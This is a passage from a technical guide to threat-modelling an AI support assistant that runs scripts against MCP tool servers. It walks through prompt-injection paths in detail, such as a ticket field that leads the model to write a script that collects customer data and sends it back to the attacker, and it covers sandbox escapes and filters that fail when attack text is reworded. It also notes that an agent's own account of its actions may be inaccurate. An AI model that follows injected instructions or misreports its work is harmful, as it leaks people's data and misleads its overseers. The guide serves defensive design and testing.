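These defences blocked all four attacks in every trial. Felendler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the defences against attackers who knew about them and adapted. They also give no false-alarm rate, which a company would need to know before letting a gate stop its engineers' work. Like other filters, the gates may fail against an attacker who keeps rewording the text.

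The gates probably provided most of the protection, because all four scripts were ordinary programs that called permitted tools. A gate could recognise an instruction in a file or an error message, but it is much harder to see how one could detect the wrong passkey, since the request, the script and the list of doors all look correct. Ordinary code could catch the error by looking up the passkey's owner in the database and comparing the name with the one in the request.

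Static checks are still useful because they take little compute and give the same result every time. For example, the host can list the tools a script calls and reject a script that sends replies when the engineer asked only for a report. It can also compare a revised script with the previous version. If the first version only read records and the revision written after an error also changes them, the host should stop and ask the engineer.

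Static checks work best when they allow only a short list of constructs, because most programming languages offer many ways to disguise a forbidden one. A Python program, for instance, can assemble a function's name from separate pieces of text while it runs. Static checks also can't predict the data a script will receive. They can show that the script looks up a customer, but often not which one, so the host still has to check each call.

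### Types of sandbox and how they fail

A sandbox mainly defends against the six effects at the end of the list of attack classes. The main types of sandbox differ in how much they share with the computer they run on, especially its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices.

| Type | What separates the script from the computer | Cost | A failure in 2025 or 2026 |
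|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Rules about which files, network connections and system functions a process can use | Almost none | OpenAI's Codex CLI could let a folder chosen by the model become the area where a script was allowed to write |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and the network, on the same kernel | Low | Flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, could let a malicious container gain access to the host computer |
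| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A second kernel, running as an ordinary program, that handles the script's system requests | Slower work with files and other system functions | A flaw in gVisor let unprivileged users access restricted files |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | More memory and usually a slower start | Attackers could combine flaws in VMware products to move from a virtual machine to the host computer |
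| Language isolate | Boundaries inside the program that runs the language, such as the V8 engine for JavaScript | Very low, but scripts can use only certain languages and functions | Google fixed several flaws in V8 that attackers had already exploited in the Chrome browser |

A script restricted by process limits or a container still shares the laptop's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat either form of isolation. A user-space kernel or a virtual machine exposes less of the real kernel, but each adds software that can have its own flaws. The failures in the table don't show which type is safest, because researchers examine some products much more closely than others.

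Varda and Pai prefer isolates to containers. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so Cloudflare can create a new one for every script and then discard it. Their design blocks general internet access and gives the script only the tools it needs. These are good reasons to use isolates, but they don't show that an isolate is harder to escape from than a container. The attacks on V8 in Chrome don't show that anyone has escaped from Cloudflare's isolates. Dunkel, whose runtime also relies on a JavaScript sandbox, explicitly does not claim to have proved it secure.

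In the Codex case, the software set the sandbox's boundary based on the model's output, so nobody had to defeat the isolation. A sandbox's limits should come from a person or a fixed configuration that the agent can't edit.

Cloudflare's design also keeps access tokens outside the sandbox and adds them to each call after it leaves. Varda and Pai conclude that the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This protects those tokens strongly, but it doesn't protect a password stored in a document. The example agent's script could fetch that document through the files server and send the password out in a reply.

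### Files and code that stay after a run

Some sandboxes keep their contents after a script finishes. Anthropic creates a new container for each request by default, but developers can reuse a container to keep its files and can restore an inactive one for up to 30 days. A script that handles one customer's ticket could therefore leave personal details in a file that a later script reads while handling another customer's.

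Saved code can carry an attack into later tasks. In Anthropic's 2025 design, an agent can store a working function and reuse it. If a malicious ticket influenced that function, the function may cause harm weeks later in a task that doesn't involve the ticket.

Cloudflare reduces this risk by letting the developer's application, not the model, decide which scripts to save. The application still has to review them, because the runtime will save even a script that failed. The support company's data-flow table needs a row for anything the sandbox stores, and the list of people who can write to that storage should include whoever wrote any text that earlier scripts copied. Deleting the sandbox after each task removes most of this problem, unless something has saved the code elsewhere.

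### Harm inside a perfect sandbox

Even if the company finds a sandbox that no script can escape, with no internet access and no stored credentials, the assistant's scripts can still call all three tool servers, which run outside the sandbox.

If the files server can still write to the host's configuration file, a script can use it to add a command there. That command will run outside the sandbox, even though the sandbox has enforced all its limits.

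The ticket and database servers can also do harm without a malicious server or a flaw in the sandbox. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to find last month's tickets from customers with expired licences and send each of those customers a renewal reminder:

1. A customer has typed an instruction to the model in the ticket's licence-number field.
2. The script passes the contents of that field to the database server, which rejects them and quotes them in its error message.
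3. The script stops, and the error message brings the customer's instruction into the model's context.
4. The model follows it and writes a new script that collects every customer's contact details.
5. The new script sends those details in its reply to the attacker's ticket.

A stronger type of sandbox wouldn't help, because the records arrive through one permitted tool and leave through another. The script also works much faster than an agent making direct calls, so it could read thousands of records before the engineer noticed that the task was taking longer than usual.

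The host could break this sequence by replacing the server's error message with a fixed code and the ticket's number, and keeping the full text in a log that the model can't read. The code would indicate that the licence number was invalid, which is enough information for the model to skip that ticket. Some legitimate errors would become harder for the model to fix, and an engineer would occasionally have to read the log.

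The company can also keep the reply tool out of scripts. The script would produce only a list of customer numbers, and the engineer would approve that list and one standard reminder. Code written by the company's developers would then look up each licence's expiry date and send the messages. A malicious ticket could still put the wrong customer on the list, but that customer would receive an unnecessary reminder rather than someone else's data.

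## Ranking the threats, choosing controls and testing the result

The support company has listed far more threats than it can deal with at once. To decide where to start, it can rank attack paths, each of which runs from something an attacker can do to the resulting harm. A path shows how separate threats combine and where a single control would stop the whole attack.

### One path and the places to cut it

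Suppose the engineer asks which product version each customer was using in last month's tickets about failed exports, and the assistant writes a script to find out. An attacker wrote one of the tickets. The attack crosses the ticket server, the model's context and the sandbox:

| Step | Boundary crossed | Control that cuts the path here | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker hides an instruction in a ticket | Stranger to ticket server | None, because customers must be able to write tickets | Everything |
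| 2. The model reads the ticket to see how tickets are laid out | Ticket server to the model's context | A filter on tool results | Wording that the filter doesn't recognise |
| 3. The model writes a script that collects every customer's contact details | Host to sandbox | A static check for tools the task doesn't need | A harmful script that uses only permitted tools |
| 4. The script looks up the customers | Sandbox to database server | A host rule that returns only version numbers, and only for the authors of the selected tickets | Those version numbers |
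| 5. The script sends the details in a reply to the attacker's ticket | Sandbox to ticket server, then out of the company | No reply tool in scripts | Data placed in a ticket search, which the vendor could read |

A stronger sandbox isn't among the controls because the script never tries to leave the sandbox.

The attacker needs every step to work, so the company can stop the attack by reliably blocking any one of them. The controls on the database lookup and the reply are the best candidates because they are ordinary code, which rewording the ticket doesn't defeat, and they block other attack paths too. The database rule also limits what a poisoned definition from the files server can do, and a script without a reply tool can't send source code to a customer.

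The most serious attack paths should have two controls that fail for different reasons. A database rule and a person who sends the replies are a better pair than a classifier and text markers, which both depend on a model interpreting the attacker's text correctly.

Longer paths are often harder to complete. Hao and Tan found that attacks with one entry point succeeded 36.5% of the time, compared with 27.3% for attacks that combined several entry points or steps. More than a quarter of the combined attacks still succeeded, so length alone is not a reason to dismiss a path.

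### Scoring impact and likelihood

A simple way to rank paths is to score each one from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then multiply. The scores below are invented, and they describe the assistant before the company adds any controls:

| Path | Impact | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket leads a script to send out customers' details | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| A ticket leads the model to change an email address, and the attacker takes over the account | 4 | 3 | 12 |
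| An update to the files server copies source code to a stranger | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The model updates the wrong customer by mistake | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| A stranger calls the database server directly | 5 | 1 | 5 |

These scores put the paths in a rough order, but a score of 10 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 5. Multiplying likelihood by impact can also give a low score to a disaster that seems unlikely, so the company could require at least one tested control on every path with an impact of 5, whatever its total score. The last row has a low likelihood only because the database server is on the company's network. If someone made the server reachable from the internet without a password, the row's score would rise to 25.

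Security teams often rank problems by CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of a single flaw from 0 to 10. Every tool on the ticket path works as its developers intended, so there is no flaw to rate, and a scanner could correctly report no vulnerability in any of them.

Checks on individual calls have the same weakness. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) describes ChainWatch, a research system that divides an attack into six stages and looks for suspicious sequences of tool calls. It aims to catch attacks in which each call is harmless on its own. Comparing the customer numbers in the assistant's log applies the same idea more simply.

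Scoring flaws separately can also mislead, as two from 2026 show. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers, had a function for testing MCP server configurations that let a signed-in user run commands on the gateway. Starlette, a web framework, had a flaw in how it checked one part of a request. Together, the two flaws let someone without an account run commands on the gateway. A team that scored them separately might have postponed fixing LiteLLM because that flaw alone required an attacker to sign in.

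Microsoft (2026) investigated a real compromise of a LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attackers probably got in through its exposed interface, and that this combination was one known way to do so. Such a gateway may hold keys for several model providers and the connection details of a database, so an attacker who gets in may be able to reach those systems too.

A severe flaw can also be on no attack path, because the company doesn't run the affected program or an attacker can't reach it. Trend Micro judged only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that AI had identified in MCP repositories to be exploitable. A team that works through scanner results in order could spend weeks on flaws that attackers can't exploit.

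### Evidence of likelihood

To learn what attackers try, researchers run honeypots, decoy systems that record whatever strangers do to them. In autumn 2025, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, put three kinds of MCP honeypot online. Scanners found every one within days, but none of the traffic was an attack designed for MCP.

That changed within months. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December and January. Their honeypots imitated AI systems in general, so the figure doesn't measure how many attackers were looking for MCP servers. However, the researchers also identified a separate campaign looking for those servers.

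By July, the search had reached machines that had nothing to do with AI. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web host. About 200 requests sought MCP servers, model services, or the settings and passwords of AI assistants, none of which the host had. Valid MCP opening messages came from 49 addresses, more than any other kind of probe. One operator can use many addresses, so there may have been far fewer than 49 attackers.

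The best documented case of exploitation involved nginx-ui, a tool for managing the web server Nginx. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, traces it to one missing authentication check on the tool's MCP interface. Rapid7 adds that the list of permitted addresses allowed everyone by default. An attacker could call every MCP tool and take over the web server without a password and without going through a model. The flaw scored 9.8 on CVSS, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned on 17 April that attackers were already using it (*Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI*, 2026).

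Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks on two MCP flaws in LiteLLM. One let any token through, even a single character. The other was in the function for testing server configurations, which attackers used to install cryptocurrency miners. Their program also returned a valid MCP reply, so the connection test appeared to succeed.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises honeypot data suggesting that such activity grew quickly over the summer, but it doesn't name the researchers, and the original report isn't published alongside it. It reports that about 1,000 sources reached an MCP server that required no password, 596 of them used the protocol and 24 went on to exploit it. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. Because only 24 sources were behind the exploitation, a few busy attackers could account for much of the increase.

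Attackers can reach many MCP servers over the internet. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started looking for them only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from its scanners finding services that already existed. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 production servers in July, tested 414 of them and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Of the tested servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, though some of those may have used fixed keys instead.

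For the support company, this is strong evidence about one kind of path, direct access by strangers. Within days, strangers will connect to any server it puts on the internet without authentication, and some of them will know how to use its tools. If the company moves the files server to the cloud, it should rate the likelihood of this path as 5 until somebody has tested the sign-in.

The evidence about tickets is much weaker. Wiz saw attackers send prompts to internet-facing agents to try to make them run commands, and some of these attacks ended with mining software on the machine. Wiz recorded the commands but not the prompts, so it reconstructed the prompts' likely wording. Attacks through support tickets take a different route, and none of these reports includes a count of tickets that contain attacks. The likelihood of 3 for the two ticket paths is therefore a judgement, based on how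 easily anyone can write a ticket and how often such attacks work in tests.

### How rare successes add up

An attack that rarely works can still be likely to work eventually. If each ticket has a chance *p* of carrying an attack that succeeds, the chance of at least one success in *n* tickets is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rates in this table are invented:

| Protection | Successful attacks per ticket | Chance of at least one in 2,000 tickets |
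|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 − 0.999^2000, about 86% |
| A filter that stops nine in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 1 − 0.9999^2000, about 18% |
| No outgoing channel | None by this route | 0% by this route |

An engineer who handles 40 tickets a day reaches 2,000 in 50 working days. With the filter, the chance reaches 86% again after 20,000 tickets, or about two working years. The filter gives the company more time, but removing the outgoing channel closes this route even if every ticket contains an attack. Attackers could still use a different route, such as changing a record, which needs its own estimate.

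The formula assumes that tickets are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance for the next. Attackers break this assumption by learning from each attempt. If the filter stops nine in ten wordings, someone who tries 22 unrelated wordings has a 90% chance of getting at least one past it. Someone who can see which attempts came close needs fewer. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it, and the filter's average block rate no longer applies to that text.

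For the same average success rate, dependence between attacks makes a year with no successes more likely and a bad year worse. Suppose all 2,000 attacks are copies of one person's text. They all fail if the model ignores the text, but if the text works, it may work hundreds of times before anyone notices. The company should therefore treat 86% and 18% as illustrations of how exposure grows, and plan for several successes in one day.

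### One test for each threat

An untested control may not work, so each threat on the list needs a test. To test the ticket path, the company can set up a copy of the assistant with invented customers, one of whom has a unique marker in their record. It then submits a ticket designed to get that record into a reply. The control fails if the marker appears in any message that leaves the system.

The tester should check the log of tool calls, as Hao and Tan do, because an agent's account of what it did may be wrong. The tester should also run the attack against each control alone. Otherwise, if the filter blocks every test ticket, a broken database rule will go unnoticed until a real attack gets past the filter.

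Testers can run many tests without the model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server is a web service that accepts requests from any program. A server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it, so a tester can sign in with the read-only account and call the write tool directly. The database should refuse every time, so one correct refusal is good evidence that the control works until someone changes the permissions.

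Tests of the model are different because the same ticket may fail today and succeed tomorrow. If 100 independent trials produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The calculation finds the highest rate *p* at which 100 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials:

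| Trials with no success | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose one ticket in 100 contains an attack (another invented figure) and 3% of attacks succeed. The chance of at least one success in 2,000 tickets is then about 45%, even though the team saw none in 100 trials. Running one ticket 100 times tests only one wording. Testing 100 wordings written by one person is better, but they may share a style that a stranger wouldn't use.

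The company should rerun the whole set whenever it changes the model, the host, a server or the protocol version. The direct tests take minutes and can run automatically before each upgrade. The model tests cost more, so the company can save the large runs for a new model and use a smaller set for routine updates. A small set can show that something has clearly got worse, but it can't show that a rare attack has stopped working.

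### What the available test tools achieve

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a survey of attacks and defences, although its title suggests a detector for vulnerable servers. It names AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, but gives no detection rate for it. It also describes the similarly named MCP-Guard, a separate system that searches for known patterns, then applies a classifier and passes uncertain cases to a language model. Of the tools in the survey, Invariant is probably the most useful for testing paths, because a team can write rules about sequences of calls and apply them to old logs or a running agent.

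*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks that used real MCP servers for finance, navigation, code repositories, web browsing and web search. Each task contained one of 20 types of attack, and software checked separately whether the user's task and the attack had succeeded. In one case, a user asks about one company's shares and a poisoned tool definition makes the agent look up another company's.

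Attacks succeeded in 29.8% to 48.2% of tests across models. The models completed only 9% to 21% of the users' tasks, partly because nearly half the attacks were meant to make the task fail. Zong and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks, and they suggest a trade-off between usefulness and safety. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from 13 models from 2025, and Anthropic's later models are both more capable and harder to mislead through tool definitions.

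The most successful attacks, at 82% on average, altered the host, for example by rewriting the user's request before the model received it. A better model can't do much about a request that has already changed, so the company has to protect the host. Zong and colleagues also tried adding a safety instruction to every request. The overall success rate fell from 39.9% to 38.7%, which could be chance. The instruction cut credential theft by about 21 percentage points but raised the success of malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones by about 9 points, so testing it only against credential theft would have greatly overstated its benefit.

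Hao and Tan tested whether fixing a server's code makes the agent safer. They built three servers with common mistakes, then added lists of permitted values, checks on sensitive arguments and better logs. The fixes took an average of 27 lines of code per server and removed all 29 problems their code checker had found. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33.3% to zero on the email server and from 75% to 50% on the cryptocurrency server, but rose from 8.3% to 25% on the document server. The comparison for each server used only 36 runs, so the rise could be chance, but a clean scan doesn't prove that attacks will fail.

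Their risk score had the same weakness. It multiplies a server's exposure by the share of that exposure that no control covers:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

The document server's exposure stayed at 18 while its coverage rose from 0.125 to 0.70. Its residual risk therefore fell by about two-thirds, from 15.75 to 5.40, even though the measured attack rate went up. Hao and Tan acknowledge that they chose the weights by hand and still need to check them against real outcomes. Until the weights are checked, such a score is more useful for spotting a missing control than for deciding that a server is safe.

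They also tested a check based on an extended bill of materials, which records what each tool can do as well as what software it contains. The check found all 12 real problems but raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 cases that had none. Its F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, was 0.727, while flagging every case would have scored 0.667. Their attack through an address in an image worked in all five runs before the fixes and in none of the five after them. This is encouraging, but five runs without a successful attack are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%.

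Some newer tools test servers from outside. *Exposed by Design* used one called Corvus, which has 34 test modules for 10 kinds of MCP vulnerability, to find its 68 problems. This kind of test suits the company's database server. It wouldn't find the ticket path, which depends on the assistant having two servers at once, neither of them flawed, so the company still needs the planted-ticket test.

### The threat register

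A threat register records these decisions where everyone can find them. The one below assumes that the company has adopted the listed controls. The owners are roles here, but a real register should name a person for each row:

| Threat | Path | Control | Owner | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket leaks another customer's record | Ticket → model → database → reply | Reads limited to the ticket's author; engineer sends replies | Support tools lead | Planted ticket seeks a marked record | Engineer sends a harmful draft |
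| A script leaks records in bulk | Ticket → script → many lookups → reply | Host checks each call; no reply tool in scripts | Support tools lead | Script requests an unrelated customer, then tries to reply | Permitted data leaks to the vendor through a search |
| An attacker takes over an account | Ticket → database write → password reset | Database account can change only licence fields | Database lead | Call the server directly to change an email address | Wrong licence date |
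| The files server becomes malicious | Update → server code → internet | Pinned version; own sandbox without internet access | IT lead | Server tries a blocked folder and an outside address | Damage to files it may still open |
| The assistant adds a startup command | Ticket → files server → host configuration | Configuration file out of the server's reach | IT lead | Try to write to the file through the server | Another program changes the file |
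| A tool definition changes | Vendor → definition → any tool | Hash check; block until someone reviews the change | Security lead | Change one word in an argument's description | Code changes behind the same definition |
| A server steals sign-in credentials | Malicious server → client → vendor's login service | Fixed client version; approved servers only | Security lead | Test server names the wrong login service | Theft from the laptop |
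| A stranger calls the database server | Network → database server | Company network only; token check on every call | Database lead | Call each tool without a token, then with another server's token | Stolen valid token |
| The model updates the wrong customer | Model error → database write | Host compares customer numbers; engineer confirms | Support tools lead | Task with two similar customer names | Wrong date for the right customer |
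| The vendor leaks tickets | Ticket server → another tenant | No passwords or unnecessary personal details in tickets | Support manager | Search a sample of tickets for passwords | Details that tickets must contain |

The owner of each row in the register needs the authority to change its control. If the support tools lead has to ask the database lead before fixing a rule, the database lead should own that row. Someone with authority over the budget should also accept each residual risk, with their name and the date recorded, because nobody has a reason to revisit a risk marked only "low". Above the table, the register should list the versions of the model, host, servers and protocol that the tests covered.

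### When to review the model

Some events should start a review as soon as they happen:

- **A change to the agent.** This includes a new model, server, tool, permission or type of task, and any move from a person starting the assistant to automatic starts.
- **A change to the protocol.** The July 2026 revision is an example, since it removed some threats and moved others.
- **A change in who can write.** If the company opens its ticket form to people without accounts, the most important path has new attackers even though no software has changed.
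- **A security advisory about a component.** AWS's *CVE-2026-18655* (2026) reported that prompt injection could make one of Amazon's MCP servers send login credentials to an attacker. Anyone who used a version before 2.0.24 had a new path to add.
- **An incident, or a test that used to pass.** The team should find out which row failed, or whether the register had no such row.

A fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, is a useful backstop but too slow as the only trigger. Wiz warns that attackers start exploiting some flaws as soon as the fix appears in public code, before they have official numbers. Someone has to follow the release notes of the programs the company runs and have permission to switch off a server.

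The clearest sign of an outdated threat model is a server in use that it doesn't list. The company can check for this automatically by comparing the hosts' configuration files and the gateway's logs with the register. Inventories can go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Servers on the public internet probably come and go faster than a company's own, and some may only have changed address, but a yearly inventory would still miss many changes.

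Less obvious signs include a tool call in the log that matches no arrow in the drawing, a database account that nobody on the team recognises, a version number in the register that differs from the one on the laptop, and an owner who has left the company. If the engineers say they never use the assistant the way the drawing shows, the team should watch them handle a few tickets and then redo the drawing.
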